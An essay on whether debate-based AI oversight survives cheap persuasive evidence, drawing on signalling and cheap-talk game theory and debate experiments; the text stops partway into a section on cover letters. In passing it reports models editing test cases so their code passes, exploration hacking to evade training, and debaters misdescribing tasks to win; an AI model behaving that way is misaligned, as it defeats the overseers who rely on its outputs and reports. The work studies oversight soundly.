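# When convincing evidence becomes cheap, does debate-based AI oversight still work?

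## AI debate and the four costs that decide whether it works

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to evaluate unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, decides which wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed the method on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

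Debate is a proposal for solving the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to reward the right behaviour in a system when people cannot efficiently judge what it does. Developers shape a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others. A program can score some outputs, by running code against a test suite or comparing a number with the known answer, but others need human judgement. Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by what a person can do. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a backflip in a robot's body, but can recognise success when they see it. For a third group, people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even with an explanation, so rewarding the answers they approve of teaches a model to produce whatever looks right.

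*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and build its paper around the most surprising one, and an expert who reads only the finished paper could easily not notice the selection. Bad rewards can also do damage beyond the task. Li and colleagues cite models that learned to edit test cases so that their code always passed, and that in some instances went on to behave dishonestly outside programming.

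Why should the judge be weaker than the debaters? For human judges the answer is simply that models may come to surpass them. For AI judges it has to do with timing. A developer training a new model already has the previous one, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe using the older model to judge the newer as a natural way for development to proceed. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward.)

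### From question to reward

In the original game, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

Each statement responds to the one before it, so the exchange follows a single line of argument and leaves out most of the possible arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this can narrow a dispute. One system submits a large change to a program. Its opponent objects that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first system traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes a single step that calls a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation.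 The opponent replies that production runs a different version from the documented one, which a judge who could never have reviewed the whole change can check.

The verdict then becomes a training signal. In the experiments that Kenton and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind in 2026, one debater, Alice, solves a mathematics problem and the other, Bob, argues that the solution is wrong. The judge, a smaller model that the training leaves unchanged, reads both and votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. A single model plays both debaters under different prompts, and the training algorithm makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. The researchers had the correct answers but kept them out of the debaters' rewards, as a developer would have to do on a question nobody can answer, so the truth could influence the training only through the judge's votes.

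Human judges can give a finer signal than a vote. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges stated a probability for each answer, and each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to its answer. A debater whose answer ended at 50% scored −1, and one whose answer ended at 80% scored about −0.32. Human judging takes a lot of time, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most debates. They also noted that the debate can stop once training is over, because a system that has learned to give answers it could defend can give them without debating.

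Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before the judge. Michael and colleagues developed consultancy with human experts in the role of the AI. The consultant defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge could ask questions. The consultant had twice as much space as a single debater, so the judge saw the same amount of argument per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, they will train the model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

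Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (LLMs are large language models) that the fixed share of wrong answers probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. They also tested open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own answer, and open debate, where one debater picks an answer and the other must oppose it, to measure how much each protocol would amplify mistakes that a model already makes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) loosened the rules further in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win. These differences affect what an experiment can show, because assigned sides guarantee that someone argues for a falsehood, while in the open formats a model does so only by mistake or by choice.

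A prover-verifier game also has only one arguing party. The prover writes a solution, and a weaker verifier accepts or rejects it. Elasky and colleagues note that some researchers have used such games mainly to make a model's reasoning easier to follow. That aim differs from finding out which of two conclusions is true.

### A dispute over the literature

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about whether the published research supports a claim, for instance that a certain statistical assumption is justified. In this example from Li and colleagues, there are 99 papers on the subject, and everyone agrees that the literature supports the claim if at least 50 of them are both correct and in its favour. Alice says that 66 papers meet this standard, while Bob says that fewer than 50 do. Both have read all the papers, but the judge has time to read only a few. A paper may fail to count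 because it favours the claim but is wrong, or because it is correct but doesn't support the claim.

Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, describe a game between a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who does not. What the sender knows is called the sender's type. The sender chooses a signal, the receiver observes it and acts, and both receive payoffs that may depend on the type, the signal and the action. In the dispute over the literature, Alice is a sender, the judge is the receiver, and there are two types, depending on whether the literature supports the claim. A signal could be a bare statement, a table listing 66 papers, or a passage from one of them. The basic model has only one sender, but its definitions still apply when we add Bob, a second sender with the same knowledge and the opposite interest.

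An equilibrium is a pattern of play in which no party could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. For the sender, this means that every signal it uses brings at least as good a payoff as any other would, given how the receiver responds. The receiver in turn takes the best action in light of what the signal implies, and works out the implication by Bayes' rule. Write p(t) for the probability that she gave to type t beforehand and σ(t, s) for the probability that type t sends signal s. Her belief on seeing s is then

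μ(t | s) = σ(t, s) p(t) / Σ σ(t′, s) p(t′),

where the sum runs over all the types t′.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds, and Alice always produces the table of 66 papers when the literature supports the claim. When it does not, she produces the same table with probability q. After seeing the table, the judge should believe the claim with probability 1/(1 + q). If q is 0, the table appears only when Alice is right, so the judge can be certain. If q is one quarter, the judge reaches 80%. If q is 1, Alice produces the table regardless, and the judge stays at 50%. Provided that neither side would gain by behaving differently, q = 0 gives a separating equilibrium, in which different types send different signals and the receiver can tell them apart. Under the same condition, q = 1 gives a pooling equilibrium, in which all types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing. Even if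 the table's wording is identical in every case, its weight as evidence depends on how often Alice would produce it when the literature does not support the claim.

The proviso matters a great deal because training searches for whatever earns more reward. A debater that starts out telling the truth may stop if some false message wins more votes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that every equilibrium of a debate game should lead the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. A standard that required only one good equilibrium would be too weak, since Kreps and Sobel show that signalling games typically have many equilibria, and training may find a different one. Training may also fail to reach any equilibrium. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies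 that would earn a high reward so that training cannot reinforce them.

### Four costs

To say that AI makes evidence cheap is to run together at least four different prices, and different parties pay them.

| Cost | Who pays | In the dispute over 99 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting | Whoever makes the statement | Writing that 66 papers support the claim, with a fluent summary of each |
| Forging | The debater who fakes an item | Producing a false paper, dataset or quotation that passes as genuine |
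| Refuting | The honest opponent | Finding a flaw in the case built on the 66 papers, and showing it |
| Checking | The judge | Establishing whether one particular paper is correct and in favour |

Making a false claim can be much easier than forging evidence for it. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters argued about a short story that the judge had not read. They could write anything they liked about the plot, but the software highlighted only verbatim quotations, so the judge knew that highlighted words were really in the story. The software did not check whether debaters quoted fairly, which is a separate matter from forgery.

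Refuting and checking are also easy to confuse, because both involve finding out that something is wrong. In the programming dispute, the opponent may search for a long time before discovering that the library versions differ, while the judge needs a minute to confirm it. Checking can also take longer than refuting. Bob may see immediately that a paper uses the wrong statistical model, but the judge may need a course in statistics before she can tell whether he is right.

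AI can lower all four costs, so whether debate still works depends on which cost falls fastest, and cheap forgery alone doesn't settle it. Suppose forging a plausible paper once cost $1,000 and checking one cost $500, and the prices are now $1 and $50. Both have become cheaper, but checking a paper has gone from half the price of forging one to fifty times the price. If checking had instead fallen to ten cents, it would be a tenth of the price of forging, and the judge would be better placed than before.

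It is not obvious whether even a single cost will rise or fall as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were better critics but also wrote outputs that were harder to criticise, so progress pushed the cost of refuting both down and up. Checking takes a human judge's time, and an hour of her reading does not become cheaper because text does. She can hand the reading to an AI model, but then she relies on that model's competence and honesty, and somebody has to oversee it too.

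### Where the truth can enter

The judge wants a verdict that depends on whether the literature supports the claim. This requires something in the game to differ between the case where it does and the case where it does not. In Kreps and Sobel's terms, the difference may be in the sender's payoffs or in the signals available to the sender. Outside their basic game, it may also be in what the receiver can learn without the sender. This gives four possibilities, two of which concern payoffs. The coming sections first look at debates where none of the four holds, then examine each in turn.

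A message may cost more to send when it is false. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so they withheld each speech until both were in to keep the delay from revealing who was lying. This suppressed a signal that came from the higher cost of lying. A cost can only provide such a signal if it differs between true and false messages. The debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 lost reward for overlong critiques, but the deduction was the same for true and false critiques of equal length, so it did not help the judge tell them apart.

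Some evidence exists only when the claim is true. Nobody can show the judge 50 correct papers in favour of a claim unless the literature contains them. On a smaller scale, nobody can produce a certified quotation unless the words are in the text. Irving and colleagues gave the limiting case, in which two debaters cannot usefully argue over how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals it.

The judge may check for herself by opening one of Alice's 66 papers, reading it and rerunning the analysis. What she finds depends on the paper, however well Alice described it. Bob often helps by telling her which paper to open, so criticism is not a separate entry here. An objection is one more message from an interested party, and the judge has no reason to prefer it to Alice's reply unless it has its own connection to the truth.

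Finally, a debater may avoid lying because it could be punished or because it dislikes lying. A protocol could take reward away from a debater whose statement turns out to be false, but only if someone detects the falsehood. An aversion to lying works even when nobody would detect the lie. Current models seem to have some of this aversion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required each debater to keep to one consistent line of reasoning, because developers tune these models to be truthful and two of them might otherwise drift towards a shared position. Those debaters had not been trained to win debates, and rewarding them for winning could weaken the aversion.

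## Cheap talk: why free, uncheckable statements cannot settle a debate

Cheap talk is communication that takes no effort to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Alice's statement that 66 papers support the claim is cheap talk if a false version would take her no more effort, if she suffers nothing later for having made it, and if the judge cannot look at the papers. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate game theory course at MIT, defines a cheap-talk game as a signalling game in which payoffs depend only on the true state of affairs and what the receiver does, not on the message. The sender can send any message in any state and cannot commit to an honest reporting rule, and the receiver cannot commit to act against her own later judgement.

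Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, also called a pooling equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the state. The receiver therefore ignores them, so the sender has no reason to change strategy. Some games also have informative equilibria, depending largely on how closely the two parties' interests align.

### One adviser with a bias

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser will reveal when its interests partly match the receiver's. In the standard example, the state θ, which might be the right size for a budget, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Only the adviser knows θ. The receiver chooses an action a and loses (a − θ)², so she wants a to equal θ. The adviser loses (a − θ − b)², so it wants her to overshoot θ by b, its bias.

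Let b be 0.1. The adviser will not report θ exactly, because a receiver who believed it would invite exaggeration: when the right budget is 0.5, the adviser would say 0.6. If she subtracted 0.1 to compensate, it would add 0.2. But a vaguer report can survive. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at x. On hearing "low" the receiver chooses the middle of the lower interval, x/2, and on hearing "high" she chooses (1 + x)/2. An adviser whose state is exactly x must be indifferent between the two words, so its favourite action, x + b, must lie halfway between her two responses:

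x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows that θ is 0.2 wants an action of 0.3. Saying "low" brings 0.15, which is closer to 0.3 than the 0.65 that "high" brings, so the adviser does better to tell the truth. This one word cuts the receiver's average squared error from about 0.083 to about 0.031.

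Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the adviser reveals only which interval contains the state. In the example, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. With a bias of b = 0.1, the difference is 0.4, so three intervals would not fit between 0 and 1. As the bias grows, the "low" interval shrinks until it vanishes at b = 0.25, and from that point on the only equilibrium is babbling.

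Nothing punishes the adviser for lying. It tells roughly the truth because the action it prefers depends on the state, and a lie would lead to an action further from what it wants. Alice, however, wants the judge to rule for her whatever the papers contain. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, explains that a sender of this kind can communicate nothing, because if two messages led to different actions, it would always send the one that led to the action it prefers. The same is true of a consultant rewarded purely for persuading, so a judge who has only its word to go on learns nothing.

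The one exception is that a sender with fixed preferences can still be informative about matters it is indifferent to. Wolitzky's example is a seller with two products who wants to sell one of them and does not care which. The seller can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Barton shows that this informative equilibrium generally disappears if the seller might have some small private reason to favour one product. The exception does not help in a debate over two answers, because the judge's only decision is between the answers, and neither debater is indifferent to it.

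### Two debaters who both know the answer

Debate adds an opponent who will contradict a lie. But when statements are cheap talk, the opponent can contradict the truth just as easily, and the contradiction does not help the judge. Consider Alice and Bob, who have read all 99 papers, before a judge who has read none. The argument needs these premises:

1. Alice and Bob both know whether the literature supports the claim, and neither knows anything relevant that the other does not.
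2. Each cares only about winning. One debater's win is the other's loss, and neither minds whether the verdict is right.
3. Both can say anything, whatever the papers contain, and a false statement costs no more than a true one.
4. The judge knows the prior odds and reads the exchange. She has no other information about the case, and nothing that comes to light later affects the debaters' rewards.
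5. The debate has a length limit, so the number of possible exchanges is finite. The debaters can predict how the judge would respond to each exchange, and they play an equilibrium.

Under any fixed way of judging, however shrewd, the judge rules for Alice with some probability J(m) after reading the exchange m. Alice wants to maximize J(m) and Bob wants to minimize it, so they are playing a zero-sum game. The game is the same whether or not the literature supports the claim, because the same statements are available and free in both cases, and the judge responds to each exchange in the same way.

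A finite zero-sum game has a value, v. Alice has a strategy that wins with probability at least v whatever Bob does, and Bob has one that keeps her to v at most. There may be many equilibria, but Alice wins with probability v in all of them. She therefore wins with probability v when she is right and with probability v when she is wrong. If p is the prior probability that she is right, the judge reaches the correct verdict with probability

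p v + (1 − p)(1 − v).

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. For instance, if p is 0.7 and v is 0.6, the judge is right 54% of the time, whereas she would be right 70% of the time if she ignored the debate and always ruled for Alice.

The result holds even if the judge can commit in advance to a rule of her choice, which ordinary cheap talk does not allow. The transcript can still be useful to someone else. If the judge ignores it, the debaters lose nothing by being truthful, and an onlooker might learn the answer from them. But if she acts on what she reads, they have something to gain by changing what they write.

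Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use the same property of zero-sum games to study debates that can work. As here, their debaters know everything about the world and want only to win, but the judge runs one experiment at the end of the debate, and the rewards depend on its result as well as on the transcript. Because the result depends on the world, the game has different values in different worlds. In their simplest version, the judge can verify a single feature of the world, and if she penalises any lie that the opponent points out, lying gives no advantage. Without the experiment, the payoffs would depend on the transcript alone, as in the case above.

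A very small departure from the premises may be enough to change the outcome, in either direction. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses AI agents that can always find evidence for any claim. The agents name their answers in turn, each having heard the ones before, and debate only if they disagree. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the judge's score for an answer, or 1 + λ if the answer is true. The judge takes the evidence at face value, even though the agents chose it.

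With two agents and two possible answers, the outcome depends on whether λ is positive or negative. If λ is slightly positive and the debate is long enough, the true answer wins any dispute. The second agent would contradict a false answer and take the whole prize, so the first gives the true answer and they share the prize. If λ is slightly negative, both agents give the false answer, even if they would mildly prefer the judge to be right. With three agents, the small advantage no longer matters, because two agents always bring more evidence than one. The outcome then depends on whether the agents are slightly altruistic or slightly malicious.

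In this model, competition amplifies any small advantage or disadvantage the truth has with the judge. Sornwanee assumes an advantage rather than deriving it, and allows that truths with little evidence behind them may be at a disadvantage. Anyone who relies on unverifiable arguments is therefore betting that the truth has an advantage with the judge.

### When each debater knows only part

The premise that both debaters know everything is important. Suppose instead that each receives a private signal that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two signals match exactly when Alice is right, which has a prior probability of one half, so neither debater can tell from its own signal who is right. Both send the judge a 0 or a 1 at the same time, and she rules for Alice if the messages match and for Bob if they differ.

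If both report their signals truthfully, the judge is right every time, and neither gains by lying. Alice wants the messages to match, but given what she knows, Bob's report is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so she wins half the time whatever she sends. The same is true for Bob. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, even though the messages are free and uncheckable and the debaters' interests are completely opposed. Alice still wins half of her debates, but now she wins the ones in which she is right.

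Wolitzky describes a similar way to toss a fair coin by conversation. Two players each name a number from 0 to 99 at the same time, then add the numbers and keep the last two digits of the sum. As long as one player chooses at random, the other cannot influence the result.

The example shows that cheap talk between opponents can be useful, but it is a poor basis for an oversight protocol. Each debater wins half the time whatever it does, so training that rewards winning gives neither a reason to stay truthful, and random messages are also an equilibrium. The honest equilibrium also depends on the even prior. If Alice is right 60% of the time, Bob wins 40% of the debates by telling the truth and 60% by lying, so he lies. If he spoke second, he could also defeat the scheme by sending the opposite of whatever Alice sent. And if the debaters knew who was right, each could work out the other's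 signal from its own, and the game would again be the same in both states.

So it matters whether the two debaters have different information. Two copies of one model, like the pair Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026, have almost the same information. The difference is greater between models from different developers, or between debaters given different documents.

### Why several experts can help when two debaters cannot

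Economists have found cases where several experts reveal much more than one, though these results don't prove that debate works. In *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), a decision maker consults two informed experts in turn. If both experts are biased in the same direction, the second adds nothing. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and letting them rebut each other can lead them to reveal everything.

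These experts, however, are advisers like those in Crawford and Sobel's model. Each wants an action some distance from the truth and would object to one that went further. For example, an adviser who wants the budget to be 0.1 too high will side with the decision maker against a budget that is 0.5 too high. Alice differs from them because no verdict can be too favourable for her.

If every expert hates some action, a judge can ask them all for the truth and threaten to take that action if they disagree. No expert then gains by being the only one to lie. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders" and gives a general condition, due to Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi, for full honesty to be possible. For any two conflicting reports, there must be an action that would deter whichever expert is lying. Debate fails this condition. When Alice and Bob both claim to be right, only a ruling for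 Bob would deter a lying Alice, and only a ruling for Alice would deter a lying Bob, so no single verdict works in both cases. A designer could add an outcome in which both lose, but that would give the debaters a shared interest in agreeing, and they could agree on a falsehood.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that a decision maker can get honest answers from two experts with even very large conflicts of interest when the question has more than one dimension. Suppose she must set one budget for hospitals and another for roads. One expert always wants to overspend on hospitals but has no bias about roads, and the other is the reverse. If she asks the hospital enthusiast about roads and the road enthusiast about hospitals, neither has a reason to lie. In general, each expert reports on the direction at right angles to its own bias. This works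 for biases of any size, as long as they do not lie along the same line. The biases of two debaters in a zero-sum game always lie along the same line, because any gain for Alice is a loss for Bob. Wolitzky adds that the range of possible states must also be wide enough for the construction to work. Ambrus and Takahashi show that if the possible states form a smooth bounded region, no fully honest equilibrium survives a small chance of expert error.

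### Competitive debate in an error-detection test

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of cheap talk to debates between language models. The judge starts with the two models' initial answers and reasons, and R₀ is the lowest error rate she could achieve from those alone. The models then compete to persuade her. Chen, Niu and colleagues prove that her error rate in the worst equilibrium for her is exactly R₀. She can always limit her error rate to R₀ by ignoring the debate. The debate can't guarantee her a lower one, because the debaters' payoffs depend only on the verdict, so however she judges, there is an equilibrium in which their messages are unrelated to the truth.

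Unlike the argument about Alice and Bob, this allows the debaters to know different things. But its conclusion is weaker, because it covers only one equilibrium, while the earlier argument covered all of them. The game with matching signals has both the honest equilibrium and the useless one.

Chen and colleagues ran their main experiment on RealMistake, a benchmark in which a model must decide whether another model's response contains an error. GPT-4 wrote the responses for three tasks: writing math problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question has an answer. Six pairings of models debated the responses, and the first debater's model also served as judge. All of these models are far behind the best of 2026. The researchers compared competitive debate with a format in which the models try to reach consensus and with their own collaborative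 format. The scores below are averages over the three tasks.

| Judge and first debater | Second debater | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
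| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Competitive debate did worse than the better model alone in every pairing, sometimes by more than 50 points. In the transcripts, debaters assigned to the wrong side misdescribed what the task required and used confident phrases such as "fundamentally flawed" to persuade the judge, which may explain the result. Where the two models had initially disagreed, an independent rater found that competitive debates had the largest share of claims that the record contradicted, and collaborative debates had the largest share that it supported.

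The table reports F2 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged responses that really contain an error) with recall (the share of errors that the judge flags) and give recall more weight. About 62% of the responses contained an error, so a judge that flagged every response without reading it would have 62% precision and 100% recall. Its F2 score would be about 89, higher than any score in the table. The collaborative format's lead of a few points over a single model is therefore poor evidence that it is better at telling good responses from bad ones. The competitive format's low scores do show that the judge missed many errors, because one side always argued that the response was fine and the judge too often accepted that argument.

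Some of the gap between the formats is also unrelated to incentives, because the collaborative protocol skips the debate when the two models already agree, while the competitive one debates everything. Giving competitive debate the same shortcut raised its scores, but they remained below the collaborative scores for every pair. Competitive debate also did worse on a test of school mathematics, scored by accuracy. Two small models in competitive debate fell from 88% to 47% as their budget grew from four model calls to eight. In collaboration they scored 90% with eight calls, and the better of them scored 91% alone.

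This is only partly the failure that the proposition describes. A judge who reasoned perfectly could ignore the debate and do no worse than without it, so an uninformative equilibrium cannot explain a drop of 50 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to judges' imperfect reasoning. The judge could also have checked the fabrications against the task's requirements, which it had, so the experiment shows a judge failing to use information rather than lacking it.

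### Can debaters have the truth as their goal?

In the collaborative format, each model still defends an assigned answer, but it is told to seek the truth with its opponent, supply what the other has missed and accept any valid point. It must also state its confidence and name a weakness in its own argument, and a program marks the quotations that match the source text. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 as debaters, removing the quotation check, confidence statement and self-criticism together lowered the score by less than one point. Most of the improvement over competitive debate therefore seems to come from the instruction to cooperate and from skipping needless debates.

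The accompanying theory goes further than an instruction by assuming that each debater's payoff is the information its message adds about the true answer, beyond what the judge already has. Collaboration's better result is unsurprising under that assumption. Chen and colleagues also define the collaborative error rate by the best equilibrium and the competitive error rate by the worst, so their ranking does not compare the two on equal terms.

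A developer can reward a debater for information about the true answer only if the developer knows that answer. Benchmarks come with answers, but nobody has the answers to the questions for which people want debate. The obvious substitutes, such as rewarding a debater for making the judge more confident, reward persuasion instead. Training debaters to be informative on questions with known answers might also make them informative on the rest, but the developer would then be relying on honesty to generalise, and could do the same with a single model and no opponent. Chen and colleagues used prompts alone and leave such training to future work. A prompt that asks for truthfulness works as long as the model is inclined to follow it, and oversight has to cope with models that may not be.

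Collaboration also needs debaters who know different things. When GPT-4o-mini collaborated with a copy of itself, the pair averaged 80.9, slightly below the 82.2 it scored alone.

None of this contradicts the experiments in which competitive debate helped the judge, including 2024 studies by Akbir Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. Chen and colleagues proved that competition does not guarantee an improvement, because one equilibrium is always uninformative. The debaters in those studies may have reached a better equilibrium, or none at all, since a model not trained to win may argue less well for a falsehood. The argument about Alice and Bob is stricter. If both debaters knew the answer and the judge still learned something, one of the argument's premises must have failed. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the third premise failed, because no debater could produce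 a highlighted quotation that was not in the story.

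## Costly signals and the handicap principle: which honest signals survive a fall in cost

The argument that Alice and Bob can teach the judge nothing relied on the premise that a false statement costs no more than a true one. If lying costs more, even a statement that nobody can check may be informative, because the judge can ask whether the sender would have gained by making it falsely. Economists and biologists developed this idea separately in the 1970s. The biologists' version, the handicap principle, wrongly holds that signals are honest because they are costly. If it were right, a technology that made persuasive text almost free would end honest signalling through text. The corrected theory is more specific about when a fall in cost does harm.

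### Job applicants and peacocks

In Michael Spence's 1973 job-market model, employers cannot tell which applicants are productive. Applicants can acquire education, which is less of a burden for productive people. If employers pay graduates more, a degree may be worth getting for productive applicants but not for the others. Employers can then infer from a degree that an applicant is productive, even if education doesn't make anyone better at the job.

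The same logic applies to effort put into a job application. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and any other worker is worth 0. Half of all applicants are able, and competition makes employers pay whatever they expect a worker to be worth. Each unit of effort costs an able applicant 1 and the others 3. Employers believe an applicant is able if and only if they put in at least e units. Able applicants will make the effort if 2 − e is at least 0, so e can be at most 2. The others will stay out if 2 − 3e is at most 0, so e must be at least 2/3. Any standard between 2/3 and 2 gives a separating equilibrium. At a standard of 1, for example, an able applicant gains 1 by meeting it, and any other applicant would lose 1.

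The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle in 1975 to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail, which seem to make survival harder. He suggested that their function is to do exactly that. A male that survives despite such a burden must be of high quality, so females can rely on the tail as evidence. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) quotes Zahavi's later claim that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". He came to argue that the cost also had to be wasteful, and that the principle covered every kind of biological signal.

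Many biologists rejected Zahavi's handicap principle until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In the model, males choose how much to invest in a signal, and a small increase in the signal reduces a low-quality male's fitness more than a high-quality male's. This difference can make honest signalling stable. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, and most of the field agreed.

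### Honest signals can be free

Grafen's model has the same structure as Spence's, and neither requires honest senders to bear a high cost. Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model supports a different idea, which Zahavi put forward in 1977, that males adjust their signals to what their condition allows. In the model, high-quality males invest efficiently and signal despite the cost. Part of the dispute is over words, since many biologists use "handicap principle" for Grafen's result. But the claim that honesty comes from the cost honest senders bear is substantive, and small changes to the job example show that this cost is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

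A cost paid in equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. If effort costs able applicants nothing but still costs the others 3 per unit, a standard of one unit separates them perfectly, and the honest signal is free. If instead a signal costs every applicant 0.8, and employers assume that anyone who doesn't send it is worthless, everyone sends it. Employers then pay the average worth of 1 and each applicant keeps 0.2, but employers learn nothing about who is able. Honesty depends on whether someone who doesn't send the false signal would lose by sending it. Peter Hurd, Szabolcs Számadó, Michael Lachmann and others developed this correction from the 1990s onwards.

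A signal can be honest even if it costs every sender the same, as long as the benefits differ. Suppose begging costs any chick 1, and a meal is worth 2 to a hungry chick and 0.5 to a well-fed one. Only the hungry chick gains by begging, so parents can believe that a begging chick is hungry.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved the general result for signals that vary continuously. A signaller asks for an amount z of some resource and gets a benefit B(z). The receiver would like to give ẑ, an amount that depends on the signaller's quality. Left alone, the signaller would usually ask for more. To make it ask for ẑ, signalling must add a further term T to its payoff, which near ẑ takes the form

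T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

The middle terms cancel the signaller's incentive to ask for a little more or less. Adding B and T leaves B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)², plus smaller terms, which is greatest at z = ẑ as long as ε is positive. D is what signalling adds to or takes from an honest signaller's payoff. It can be negative (a cost), zero, or positive, in which case the signaller benefits from the signal even apart from the response. D doesn't affect where the maximum lies, so honesty depends on how the payoff changes when the signaller departs from the truth.

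### When the price falls

AI reduces the cost of producing text for everyone who uses it. If both costs in the job example fall tenfold, to 0.1 per unit of effort for able applicants and 0.3 for the others, able applicants will put in up to 20 units and the others will give up at about 6.7. Employers can still separate the two groups, but they have to ask for ten times as much effort. At the lowest standard that works, an able applicant's total cost is still 2/3, because they put in ten times the effort at a tenth of the cost per unit.

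| Cost per unit, able applicants | Cost per unit, others | Highest possible signal | Standards that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | No limit | 2/3 to 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | No limit | 6.7 to 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 5 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | No limit | None that is stable |
| 0.1 | 3 | 5 | 2/3 to 5 |

If no signal can exceed 5, the lower costs do destroy separation, because reaching 5 costs a less able worker only 1.5 and passing for an able one brings 2. Job applications could plausibly have such a ceiling, because once a letter answers every point in a short job description, there is nothing left to tailor.

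With a ceiling on the signal, employers learn less from it gradually as costs fall. When the maximum signal costs the less able applicants 1.5, one third of them send it in equilibrium. Employers are then 75% sure that a maximum signal comes from an able applicant and pay 1.5 for it, so the remaining two thirds would gain nothing by sending it. If all the less able sent it, employers would be back at even odds and would pay only 1, which does not cover the cost. Once both costs have fallen fifteenfold, the maximum signal costs the less able only 1, so all of them can send it and employers learn nothing from it.

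Equal costs cause a more basic failure. If effort costs everybody 0.1 per unit, any standard worth meeting for the able is equally worth meeting for the others. At exactly 20 units both groups would be indifferent, so they could happen to behave differently, but neither would have a reason to keep doing so. Raising the cost to 1 or 100 per unit doesn't help if it is still the same for everybody.

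The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which the signal's cost falls only for able applicants. More standards then separate the two groups than at the old costs, even with the ceiling. A fall in cost therefore does harm only when it removes the difference in cost between honest senders and the others, or when a ceiling stops honest senders from sending signals that are too costly for the others.

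### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Cover letters offer a test of this account, because generative AI made them easier to tailor within a few months. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, posted from January 2021 to July 2024 with budgets between $30 and $250. They divided the data at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 the platform added its own tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button for workers on certain paid plans. Employers cannot see who has used it.

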